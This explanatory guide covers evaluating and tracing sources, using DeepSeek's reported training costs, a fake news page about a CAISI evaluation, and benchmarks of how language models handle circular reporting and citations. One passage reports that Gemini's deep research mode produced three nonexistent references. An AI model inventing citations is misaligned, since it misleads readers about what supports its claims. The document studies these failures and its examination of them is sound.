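In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts compared an A5 item (an excellent source, an improbable claim) with an E1 item (an unreliable source, a confirmed claim). They rated the information in the A5 item as more trustworthy, but the information in the E1 item as more likely to be accurate. The word "trustworthy" seems to have drawn their attention to the source, even though the question was about the information. A second group, of 175 people with little or no training, also rated A5 as more trustworthy but showed no clear difference on accuracy.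 These experiments didn't test language models, but it is easy to ask a model whether a claim is likely to be accurate instead of whether to trust it.

### What American analysts have to write down

A two-character code hides the reasons behind it. US intelligence agencies have to give theirs in words, under rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The main rules are in ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 206, or ICD 206. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, lists the current version under 22 January 2015. Leaving out the parts about classified material, an analyst who follows it takes these steps:

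1. Cite a source whenever the text refers to one directly or a judgement depends on one.
2. Cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form.
3. Record who produced it, its title and its date, with an identifier exact enough for a reader to find it again. If the date of an online posting is unknown, give the date of access.
4. Describe what affects the source's quality, such as its age, completeness, expertise, access to the facts, motives and possible bias.
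5. Summarise the sources as a group, including their weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgements, and where they corroborate or contradict each other.
6. Keep a record of anything that may change or disappear, such as a web page, for at least a year.

ODNI strongly encourages the fifth step but does not require it. Its general directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, also calls for the descriptions in the fourth step.

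A model could do most of this in two sentences, which would tell a reader more than eight links would. For the invented tender, it might write, "This Chinese-language procurement notice directly records what the institute asked for, but it doesn't show that anyone supplied the chips. The seven English articles all derive from it, so they don't confirm it."

In December 2024 ODNI issued a companion standard, ICS 206-01, for public and commercial information. According to the specialist blog Pangea Research, a citation of data that a provider has repackaged should identify who created the original, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. Analysts must also cite any AI tool they used, in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. By this standard, a chatbot's answer is a source with a version, a prompt and known weaknesses, and anyone who passes it on should disclose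 that it came from a chatbot.

The public rarely benefits from these rules directly, because ICD 206 orders agencies to remove the sourcing information from any product intended for public release. Outside readers of a published US intelligence assessment of Chinese AI therefore have no source notes to show whether it rests on excellent evidence or very little. The agency's record may justify a high letter, but the number has to be based on other evidence and stays at 6 if there is none.

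### Leaving the page

These methods assume that the reader already knows roughly what kind of source they are reading. The quickest way to find out what an unfamiliar website is, often, is to look it up elsewhere, which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, called lateral reading. The reader glances at the page, then opens new tabs and searches for the publisher, the people the page quotes and its main claim before deciding whether it deserves more attention.

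Wineburg and McGrew identified the habit in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) by asking 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates to think aloud as they judged live websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, but historians often wavered and most students preferred the College's. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study its logo, domain name and layout, all of which a site's owner controls. The fact-checkers quickly left to find out who was behind each site, and they reached better conclusions in a fraction of the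 time.

Fact-checkers might have done better for other reasons, such as years of practice, so *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether teaching the technique helps. Teachers in an urban school district gave 271 high-school students six 50-minute lessons, while 228 similar students took their regular classes. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. This is good evidence that people can learn lateral reading fairly quickly, though it doesn't show that the same instructions would help a language model.

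A model with a search tool is well placed to try it, since it can easily run three extra queries. The main difficulty is that a search for the claim itself may return only copies of the page the model is trying to check. Searches for the publisher and the people quoted are more useful because they are more likely to lead to someone with independent knowledge.

### Published ratings of outlets

Several organisations have already done part of this work by rating news outlets. NewsGuard scores news sites on practices such as correcting errors and disclosing ownership. AllSides labels outlets by political leaning, while Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check rate both leaning and reliability. To use a rating, a reader looks up the outlet, checks whether the rating measures politics or reliability, reads the reasons and the date, and then returns to the claim. People often skip checking what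 the rating measures, but an outlet's political leaning doesn't show whether its reporting is accurate.

Models can also produce such ratings from memory. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets, and compared their ratings with those of human experts. The average rank correlation was 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information about it, while the smaller ones made more errors. All nine showed a liberal bias in their ratings of US outlets, and giving a model a partisan role pulled its ratings strongly towards that side.

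The models' ratings were much closer to each other than to the experts' ratings, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models. So if three chatbots give a website the same rating, they may all be making the same mistake.

Obscure sites are even harder to rate. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) compared the political labels that GPT-4 gave to news sites, based only on their web addresses, with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. The labels GPT-4 gave agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but it declined to label about two-thirds of the sites, most often the unpopular ones. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models' ratings with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check and found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language, but anyone can imitate sober language. The models in all three studies are old,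 and newer ones may know more outlets, but nobody will have rated a site that appeared last month.

### An invented director and some accurate figures

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US federal body that evaluates AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. An anonymous web page, *DeepSeek V4 Pro Trails US AI by 8 Months*, retells the evaluation in the style of a news report.

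The page has no author, no date and no link to the evaluation. Its web address suggests a site about sports betting, and the related articles are about a smart ring, Spotify's playback speed and Windows 11. This justifies an F for the source, but it doesn't yet show that any particular statement is false.

The page twice quotes "Dr. Lisa Chen, CAISI director". A search for who held that post turns up an article in MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, in which a NIST spokesperson confirmed that Chris Fall had taken over. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a July 2026 report on his resignation, Fall was appointed in April, so he was director when the evaluation came out. Because the page is undated, the directors before and after him are worth checking too. Collin Burns preceded him, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director when he left.

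The remaining checks need only CAISI's own report. The grades in the table use the NATO number and, except in the second row, rate whether CAISI reported the claim.

| Statement on the page | Result of the check | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro trails leading US models by about eight months | CAISI's estimate is the same | 1 |
| CAISI's director is Dr. Lisa Chen | Chris Fall held the post | 5 |
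| The model fell short in advanced mathematics | It scored 96 to 97% on three mathematics tests, above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on each | 5 |
| It scored well on multilingual tasks | CAISI tested five subject areas, and none was multilingual | 5 |
| It is about a generation behind GPT-5 | CAISI found that it performs similarly to GPT-5 | 5 |
| It fell short in complex coding | It scored 44% on CAISI's own coding test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 | 1 |
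| An analyst called Mark Torres warned of "dual-use concerns" | The page names no employer and gives no link | 6 |

A 1 in this table means that the page copied CAISI correctly, not that a second source has confirmed the eight months.

Someone who checked only the headline would have found it accurate and might then have trusted the rest. The false quotations are the most harmful part. In one, the supposed director says an eight-month gap "can determine market leadership and national security advantages". CAISI's report contains neither this statement nor any quotations. According to the page, the report "underscores the need" for export controls, a subject CAISI didn't mention. A model that relied on this page would attribute the alarm to a US official. These errors don't show who wrote the page, or whether a language model did.

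In practice a model wouldn't need all these checks. When a page describes an official report, the model can open the report itself, which here would have exposed most of the page's errors at once. The answer can then cite CAISI and leave the page out.

### What a good grade doesn't guarantee

CAISI is part of a government that is competing in this contest. When Fall took over, a Commerce Department spokesperson told MeriTalk that he would help ensure "America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". MeriTalk also relays a *Washington Post* report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration. By the autumn the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*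 (2026) relayed a report that three of the agency's senior officials would soon answer to two White House officials.

This is a good reason to look at which results outsiders can check, though none of it is evidence that anybody changed a test score. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, and it described its method. It also reported findings favorable to DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests. But CAISI has not made its coding test public, so outsiders can't rerun one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst. CAISI's leadership also changed three times in a few months, so its letter rating should be dated.

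Developers are in a similar position when they test their own models. DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look about as capable as US models two months old, a much smaller gap than CAISI found. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result, which suggests that DeepSeek didn't invent its scores. The two sets of results differ largely because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. A developer can publish only accurate scores and still mislead by leaving out the tests on which its model did badly. So when a language model reports a developer's figures, it should name the developer and look for results on tests that the developer didn't choose. For facts such as how long training took, the developer's report may be the only source.

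Ranking sources by type also undervalues specialists. Federal News Network, an established outlet, covered the 2024 sourcing standard and gave useful context, such as the fact that the previous version had not been public. But it left out what a citation must contain when a provider has repackaged someone else's data. Pangea Research, a little-known blog, quotes the standard's definitions and explains that rule in detail. Many of the models in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues preferred a newspaper to an individual, and would probably have chosen the worse source here. A blog that names its documents and quotes them exactly is easy to check, which is a better reason to use it than its reputation.

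Finally, a rating of an outlet can be accurate and have no bearing on the claim. The Reuters story about the three officials appeared on the website of KELO, a radio station in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. KELO did no reporting, and Reuters was relaying a story from The Information, a technology news site, which had relied on an unnamed White House official. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. However highly a rating service scores KELO or Reuters, the claim still depends on one anonymous official's account of a plan. B3 would be a fair grade, at least until the government announces the move or someone finds that the three officials are still in their old jobs.

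## Tracing a claim back to its origin

Tracing a claim means working backwards from a page that repeats it to its origin, the earliest source anyone can find, and noting what changed on the way. KELO's story about the three officials led back through Reuters and The Information to one unnamed White House official. That claim changed little as it was repeated, but the reported cost of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, changed a great deal. Web pages put it at $294,000, $2 million, $6 million and "billions", and all four figures go back to three documents.

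### The steps in order

1. Write down the exact claim, including the number, what it measures, the date and whoever is supposed to have said it. A search can test "DeepSeek says it built R1 for $6 million", but "Chinese AI is cheap" is too vague to trace.
2. Follow the links and attributions. If a page has no links, look for a phrase such as "according to Reuters" or a credit at the bottom, and go there next.
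3. Search for the most distinctive number or phrase. Writers round numbers when they repeat them, so "$6 million" will mostly turn up commentary, while "2.788M H800 GPU hours" is likely to turn up the original. If the original may be in another language, search in that language too.
4. Sort the results by date. Sites sometimes republish old stories under a new date, and a paper can have several versions, so check what the date refers to.
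5. Open the earliest document and read the passage around the number, along with any table and notes. The abstract or a search snippet isn't enough.
6. Compare the passage with the claim on four points: scope (what the number covers), units, date, and qualifiers such as "estimated" or "excluding".
7. Record what each page along the way dropped, added or changed.
8. Decide whether to stop.

A model can reasonably stop tracing a claim when it reaches the record of the event or measurement itself, when new searches return only pages it has already seen, or when nothing earlier could change the answer. For DeepSeek's cost figures, the search ends at DeepSeek's own papers. The company presumably has older internal logs, but nobody outside can read them.

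### What DeepSeek's own figures covered

The $6 million was originally the cost of a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek later developed into R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) multiplies V3's 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour's work by one chip) by an assumed rent of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. This is an estimate of what the chip time would have cost to rent. The GPU hours and the dollar figure cover only the training that produced the finished model.

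The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, included no cost figure. DeepSeek added one in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assumes the same rental price, so one table can show the costs from both papers.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
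| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The first three rows add up to the $5.576 million and the last three to the $294,000, for a total of about $5.87 million. The R1 paper also mentions preparatory experiments with a smaller model on an older type of chip, the A100, but its table doesn't include those experiments.

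### How V3's cost became R1's

A week after R1's release, as US technology shares fell sharply, McKenna's *Fortune* article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the company said it had made R1 "in two months for under $6 million". DeepSeek had given those figures for V3, whose main training took a little under two months. The article applied them to R1 and used the word "made", which covers much more than the final training whose cost DeepSeek had reported.

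Further down, McKenna quotes Gavin Baker, a hedge fund manager, who called the $6 million price tag for R1 wildly misleading and pointed to the sentence in the V3 report about excluded costs. A model that retrieved only the article's opening paragraphs would have missed this qualifier.

The error soon also appeared in machine-written text. *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on a system that writes long reports, includes a sample that compares R1's "estimated training costs of approximately $5.58 million" with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

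The chip time for V3 and R1 together does come to slightly under $6 million at the assumed rental price, so the number was, by coincidence, about right for a claim DeepSeek had not made. It was still wrong in January to attribute that claim to DeepSeek and to suggest that $6 million covered everything needed to build the model. Someone who compared only the numbers would have missed both errors.

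### How a later stage became the whole model

The opposite error appeared in September 2025, when CTV News carried a Reuters story reporting that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1. The story didn't mention V3, and it set the figure beside Sam Altman's remark that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI much more than $100 million. A foundation model is the general model that a developer trains first and then adapts. DeepSeek adapted V3 to make R1, so the comparable figure was V3's $5.576 million.

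The story's figures also suggested that its account of the training was incomplete. It gave R1's training time as 80 hours on 512 chips. That is 40,960 GPU hours, or about $82,000 at $2 an hour, far short of $294,000. The R1 paper accounts for the rest. R1-Zero took another 198 hours on the same number of chips, and creating the training examples took 5,000 GPU hours. Multiplying the figures like this often shows whether a news story has left out part of a total.

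Another site ran the same Reuters text as *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025). The $294,000 came on top of the $5.576 million, but that headline treats it as a correction. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* also presented the $294,000 as the full training cost. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* went further and used the figure against Dario Amodei, who had projected in 2024 that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. The article described his projection as "completely shot down", but the cost of one later stage of one model is very weak evidence about what building a new model could one day cost.

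Some derivative pages did better. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* credits Reuters but also explains, as the Reuters story did not, that the figure excludes the much larger cost of V3. It then cites outside estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for V3, without mentioning DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report, also explains in the text that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading says the company made the model for $300,000.

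Secondary reports also introduced smaller errors. The R1 paper gives a training cost of $294,000, or about 2.08 million yuan, which became "$2 Million" in the headline of *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover*. DeepSeek wrote its chip count as "64*8", which is 512. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* dropped the asterisk and gave the count as 648. Such errors can help trace a claim. If a second page also says that DeepSeek trained R1 on 648 chips, it probably copied the first or shares a source with it.

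### How a server estimate became a training cost

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published the best-known challenge to the $6 million figure. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Debates* that treating the cost of the final training run as the whole cost was like treating the price of one part as the price of the product. This was a fair criticism of the headlines. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, and that running them cost another $944 million.

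The $1.6 billion covers much more than R1. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and according to Patel and colleagues the two use them for trading, research, training and serving models to customers. DeepSeek can also reuse the servers to train its next model. The estimate helps show the size of DeepSeek's operation, but neither it nor the $294,000 is the cost of R1. The article's subtitle includes the phrase "True Training Cost", which encourages readers to mistake the estimate for that cost.

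TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* puts "training costs" in the billions in its headline, and its text describes $1.6 billion as SemiAnalysis's finding on the cost of R1. It also misnames the H800 chip as the "H8000".

In June 2026, The Monexus' *The $6 Million Lie* presented the same estimate as new. It described the $944 million as an annual cost, which Patel and colleagues had not done, and put the true spending "comfortably above $2 billion". It called the $6 million story "almost entirely fiction", although the V3 report states both the calculation and the exclusions. It also emphasized the lack of computing figures in the R1 paper, although DeepSeek had published them nine months before the article appeared. The only source listed on the page is a YouTube video.

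The January headlines made DeepSeek look cheaper than it was, and the billion-dollar headlines made it look deceptive. Both did so by changing what was being measured while keeping the words "training cost". An answer can avoid this by naming the quantity each time. Asked what R1 cost, a model could write:

DeepSeek puts the chip time for R1 at $294,000, on top of $5.576 million for V3, the model R1 is based on. Both figures assume a rent of $2 per GPU hour and leave out earlier research. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers DeepSeek shares with a hedge fund had cost about $1.6 billion, but that isn't the cost of any one model. The full cost of developing R1 isn't public.

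### Checking the origin by calculation

Tracing a claim shows what DeepSeek said, but checking whether it is true requires evidence that doesn't simply repeat the company's total. Shortly after R1's release, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, checked the V3 figure by estimating how much arithmetic the training required.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

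6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI assumed that each chip could perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 2.664 million hours of chip time would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek would have needed about 23% of that capacity, which is believable because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated it. If the true cost had been ten times larger, the chips would have run at little more than 2% of capacity.

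This check is only partly independent. Epoch AI could confirm the model's size from a file that DeepSeek published with it, but the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek alone. If the company had used far more data than it reported, the calculation would not reveal it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a standard rule for how much data suits a model of a given size to estimate 13.4 trillion tokens and about 2.5 million GPU hours. This is weak support for DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, because a developer is free to ignore the rule.

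The second calculation has GPU hours close to DeepSeek's, but its cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it uses a lower assumed price per GPU hour. GPU hours are therefore a better number to compare between sources than cost.

Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1, Epoch AI also estimated it at about $1 million, but warned that DeepSeek had not said how many questions the model practised on at each step. DeepSeek later gave a figure less than a third of that estimate. Patel and colleagues had interpreted the omission differently, writing that disclosure would have shown DeepSeek had more chips than its story suggested. If the later figures are accurate, the number DeepSeek left out was small.

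### When the origin is out of reach

Some traces end before they reach a document that anyone can check. The answer should then identify the last source reached, so that readers don't mistake a second-hand account for the original.

If the origin is behind a paywall, the answer should distinguish what is free to read from what isn't. SemiAnalysis put its $1.6 billion estimate in the free part of its article but refers readers to its own model of the chip market for detailed analysis. An answer can cite the estimate and add that the article doesn't show how the firm reached it. If the whole original is paywalled, the answer should name the page that relays it, as in "according to TweakTown's summary of a SemiAnalysis report". That attribution matters here because the summary was wrong.

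If a claim comes from an anonymous source, the answer should report what the person was in a position to know, which outlet spoke to them and whether anyone disputes the claim. According to the September Reuters story, unnamed US officials told the agency in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips, which US law barred Nvidia from exporting to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. An answer should include both statements and should not change "officials" to "the US government has confirmed".

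Some claims trace back to a person who gives no source. Alexandr Wang told CNBC in January 2025, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." A few days later, Patel and colleagues put the number of H100s at about 10,000. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from the wider family that includes the H100, and noted that some people had confused the two. A language model that repeats Wang's number should add that he gave no evidence for it. He may have misread someone else's estimate, but nothing here establishes that, so the model shouldn't claim it.

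A claim can also circulate with no identifiable origin. *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (投中网, November 2026), an article on a Chinese investment site about DeepSeek's latest funding round, included a summary of what American podcasts had been arguing, which was that people had misread the $6 million figure and that the real cost may have been hundreds of millions of dollars. That is plausible if it includes years of research, and in January 2025 Baker had suggested a similar sum for prior research. But neither he nor the summary gives a breakdown. A model that finds no better source should call the figure a guess or leave it out.

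### Why ten copies are worth one report

Once a trace has shown which pages share an origin, it is possible to calculate how much they should count for together. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then finds a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by three:

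1/4 × 3 = 3/4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4) ≈ 43%

A second report with separate evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds by three again. A site that merely copies the first report would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so the copy leaves the odds unchanged.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 4 | 69% |
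| Ten copies of one report | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Ten copies, wrongly counted as independent | 59,049 to 4 | over 99% |

The claim is therefore still more likely false than true after ten copies, but a reader who counts each page as separate evidence would consider it settled. The error grows quickly because that reader triples the odds with every extra copy.

Many pages fall between a copy and an independent report. Suppose an editor phones the source before reprinting a story, and would print it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. The reprint multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1.5, which raises the probability from 43% to 53%. An endorsement by someone famous may add no evidence, as when Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of Wang's claim about the 50,000 chips.

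Separate writing doesn't guarantee independence either, since two reporters can each write an original story after a briefing by the same official. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges whether sources are independent. The model must identify where each source's support for the claim ultimately comes from, called its "evidence root", and group the sources by root instead of by outlet. Under this rule, the Reuters story on CTV News, its retitled copy and The Decoder's article form one group, and SemiAnalysis's estimate would be in another.

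### Do models notice circular reporting?

Circular reporting occurs when several sources seem to confirm a claim but all draw on the same original source. Some models favour repeated text whatever its source, so a research agent that finds five pages repeating the same claim may report a consensus. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented cases. In one case, several pages give 1204 as the founding date of a fictional place, and their citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Each model received five pages, including the weak original source, and answered a question about the claim. Another model then judged whether the answer presented the claim as established fact.

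GPT-4o-mini did so in 96% of the cases, GPT-4o in 72%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29%, o3 in 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. These last five models accepted the claim between 79% and 100% of the time when the researchers replaced the weak origin with at least two independent primary records, so they weren't simply refusing to commit.

However, when a forum poster admits to guessing, that is a strong hint that the claim is unreliable. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral tone and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still treated one shared origin very differently from two separate ones. Haiku and Sonnet now accepted most of the claims with a shared origin, so their earlier caution had depended on how the origin was worded. Commentators on AI rivalry rarely admit to guessing, so this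 second test is probably the better guide to how a model would handle their claims.

Models also didn't always use information about a shared origin when they had it. The researchers gave the most credulous model a map of the citations in 30 cases, and it still presented 22 of the claims as established. When they told it that the claim rested on one weak source, it presented none as established. GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak origins when asked directly. But when it wrote a summary for the next model in a chain, 76 of the resulting answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary reduced that to three. Step 7 of the procedure therefore needs to end in a plain conclusion, such as "five pages, one unverified origin", that stays with the claim whenever someone passes it on.

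The test used invented cases and supplied every page, including the origin. On the web a system also has to find the origin and work out who copied whom, often without links. Metales and colleagues measured how well software does the second part. They used an AI assistant to help sort 150 pairs of articles that a text-matching program had flagged as copies:

| Relationship between the two articles | Pairs |
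|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Two titles with the same owner | 40 |
| Licensed content, such as a syndicated column | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished from another outlet | 1 |
| False match, usually from shared page text such as a login notice | 27 |

Fewer than half of the true copies were news-agency stories, so looking for a Reuters or Associated Press credit would miss most of the others. The program linked 92% of reprints to their originals even after the researchers had removed the agency credit and cut the ending. But when three language models each reworded 200 articles while keeping the facts, the program linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

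Metales and colleagues then compared the names in each article. A reporter who does new work usually names new people, places or organisations, whereas a rewrite mostly repeats the old ones. The comparison separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on a shared source. A page with several new names may therefore still come from the same source as the others.

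### What research agents cite

Research agents are supposed to save people from tracing claims themselves, but some cite derivative pages instead of the original far more often than others. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their deep research modes on a life sciences topic, with instructions to avoid reviews and anything that wasn't research. ChatGPT and Claude cited only original research papers. In each run, Gemini cited five to ten non-academic pages, such as blogs and tutorials, and three to eight review articles. It also produced three references that didn't exist.

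*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) had less encouraging results. In reports on language technology, Google's and OpenAI's agents both relied mostly on survey papers and summaries rather than original sources, and both cited social media. The two evaluations were small and covered academic topics, where papers usually list their sources, and the systems have since changed. Neither evaluation gives a rate for political news, where claims are often harder to trace.

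A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked whether the links cited by 14 models opened, led to a page on the topic and supported the statement. The models did well on the first two checks, but every provider did worst on factual support. That support got worse as the agents searched more, even though the links still looked good. A long list of citations is therefore weak evidence that anyone has traced the claims.

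### Tracing numbers automatically

The simplest automatic check is to search the cited source for the number in the answer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested this on papers written by AI research agents. The check found nearly every number that came from a source, but it also accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that had the wrong source or none. A long document contains so many numbers that one will often match by chance. A stricter version, which scored where the number came from as well as its value, made few false matches but missed more of the genuine ones.

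A check that only matched values would also have passed several of the worst statements about DeepSeek. The V3 report does contain $5.576 million, and SemiAnalysis's article does contain $1.6 billion, but the statements used these numbers to describe something other than what the sources described. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing reports by AI financial analysts, addresses this by recording the exact passage each number came from, its company, concept, period, unit and scope, and whether the writer copied or calculated it. For the $294,000, the scope would be "R1-Zero, training examples and R1; excludes V3", which a program could compare with the claim.

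Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) reports a test on the statement that DeepSeek trained V3 for about $5.6 million using "2,788M" GPU hours. The human annotator marked it correct. The AI checker rejected it because the figure should have been 2.788 million GPU hours, a thousandth of the number given. But the checker also labeled the $5.6 million a community estimate that didn't appear in DeepSeek's paper. As evidence, it quoted a sentence from the paper's abstract, which gives the GPU hours but not the cost. The $5.576 million figure is in the introduction, a few pages later.

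## Comparing measurements that disagree: how far Chinese AI trails American AI

Like the figures for R1's cost, many of the figures for how far China is behind in AI conflict because they cover different things. During 2026, a model that searched for an answer could have found two months, eight months, 3% and no gap at all. Some of these figures estimate capability lag, the time it takes one country's best model to reach a level of ability after the other country's has. Others are differences in test scores, and one widely repeated figure is a forecast.

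CAISI published several of the measurements. After its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from the Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. It then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI.

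Other figures mostly reach readers second-hand. Live in the Future's blog post *DeepSeek Says It's 2 Months Behind GPT-5. NIST Says 8* repeats a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeat two figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* was the boldest verdict. The latest figure appears in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

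| Who | When in 2026 | Basis | Result for China | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April | V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months behind, as CAISI reads the data | Sells the model |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2026 edition | Public tests | 2.7% behind | None obvious |
| CAISI | May | V4 Pro on nine tests, two of them not public | About 8 months behind | Part of the US government |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 on nine tests, one of them not public | Level with a US model six months older | Part of the US government |
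| Bloomberg Intelligence | June and October | Differences in performance scores | 6% behind, then about 3% | Sells research to investors |
| Axios | July | Kimi K3's place in public rankings | Lead "erased" | Needs readers |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July | Kimi K3 on hacking tasks | "Significantly below" the best US models | Parts of two governments |
| DeepSeek researchers, as relayed by the press | October, reported in November | Internal forecast | Up to 9 months behind, on one condition | Unclear, since nobody has named who passed it on |

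The "two months" figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, and DeepSeek seems to have made a more modest claim. Daily AI Bites' *CHINA'S DEEPSEEK V4 IS HERE* quotes the company as saying that V4 lags "about 3 to 6 months behind state-of-the-art frontier models". The site is sensational, so a language model should look for that sentence in DeepSeek's own report before using it. But the quotation undercuts the site's story of an American nightmare, so the site is less likely to have invented it.

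### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams, where its name is item response theory. Each AI model plays the part of a student and each task the part of an exam question. A model's chance of success depends on its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is a logistic function. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

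The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

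3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance (12.5/13.5). In July CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio about 14. The two descriptions differ only by rounding, and the chance is still about 93%.

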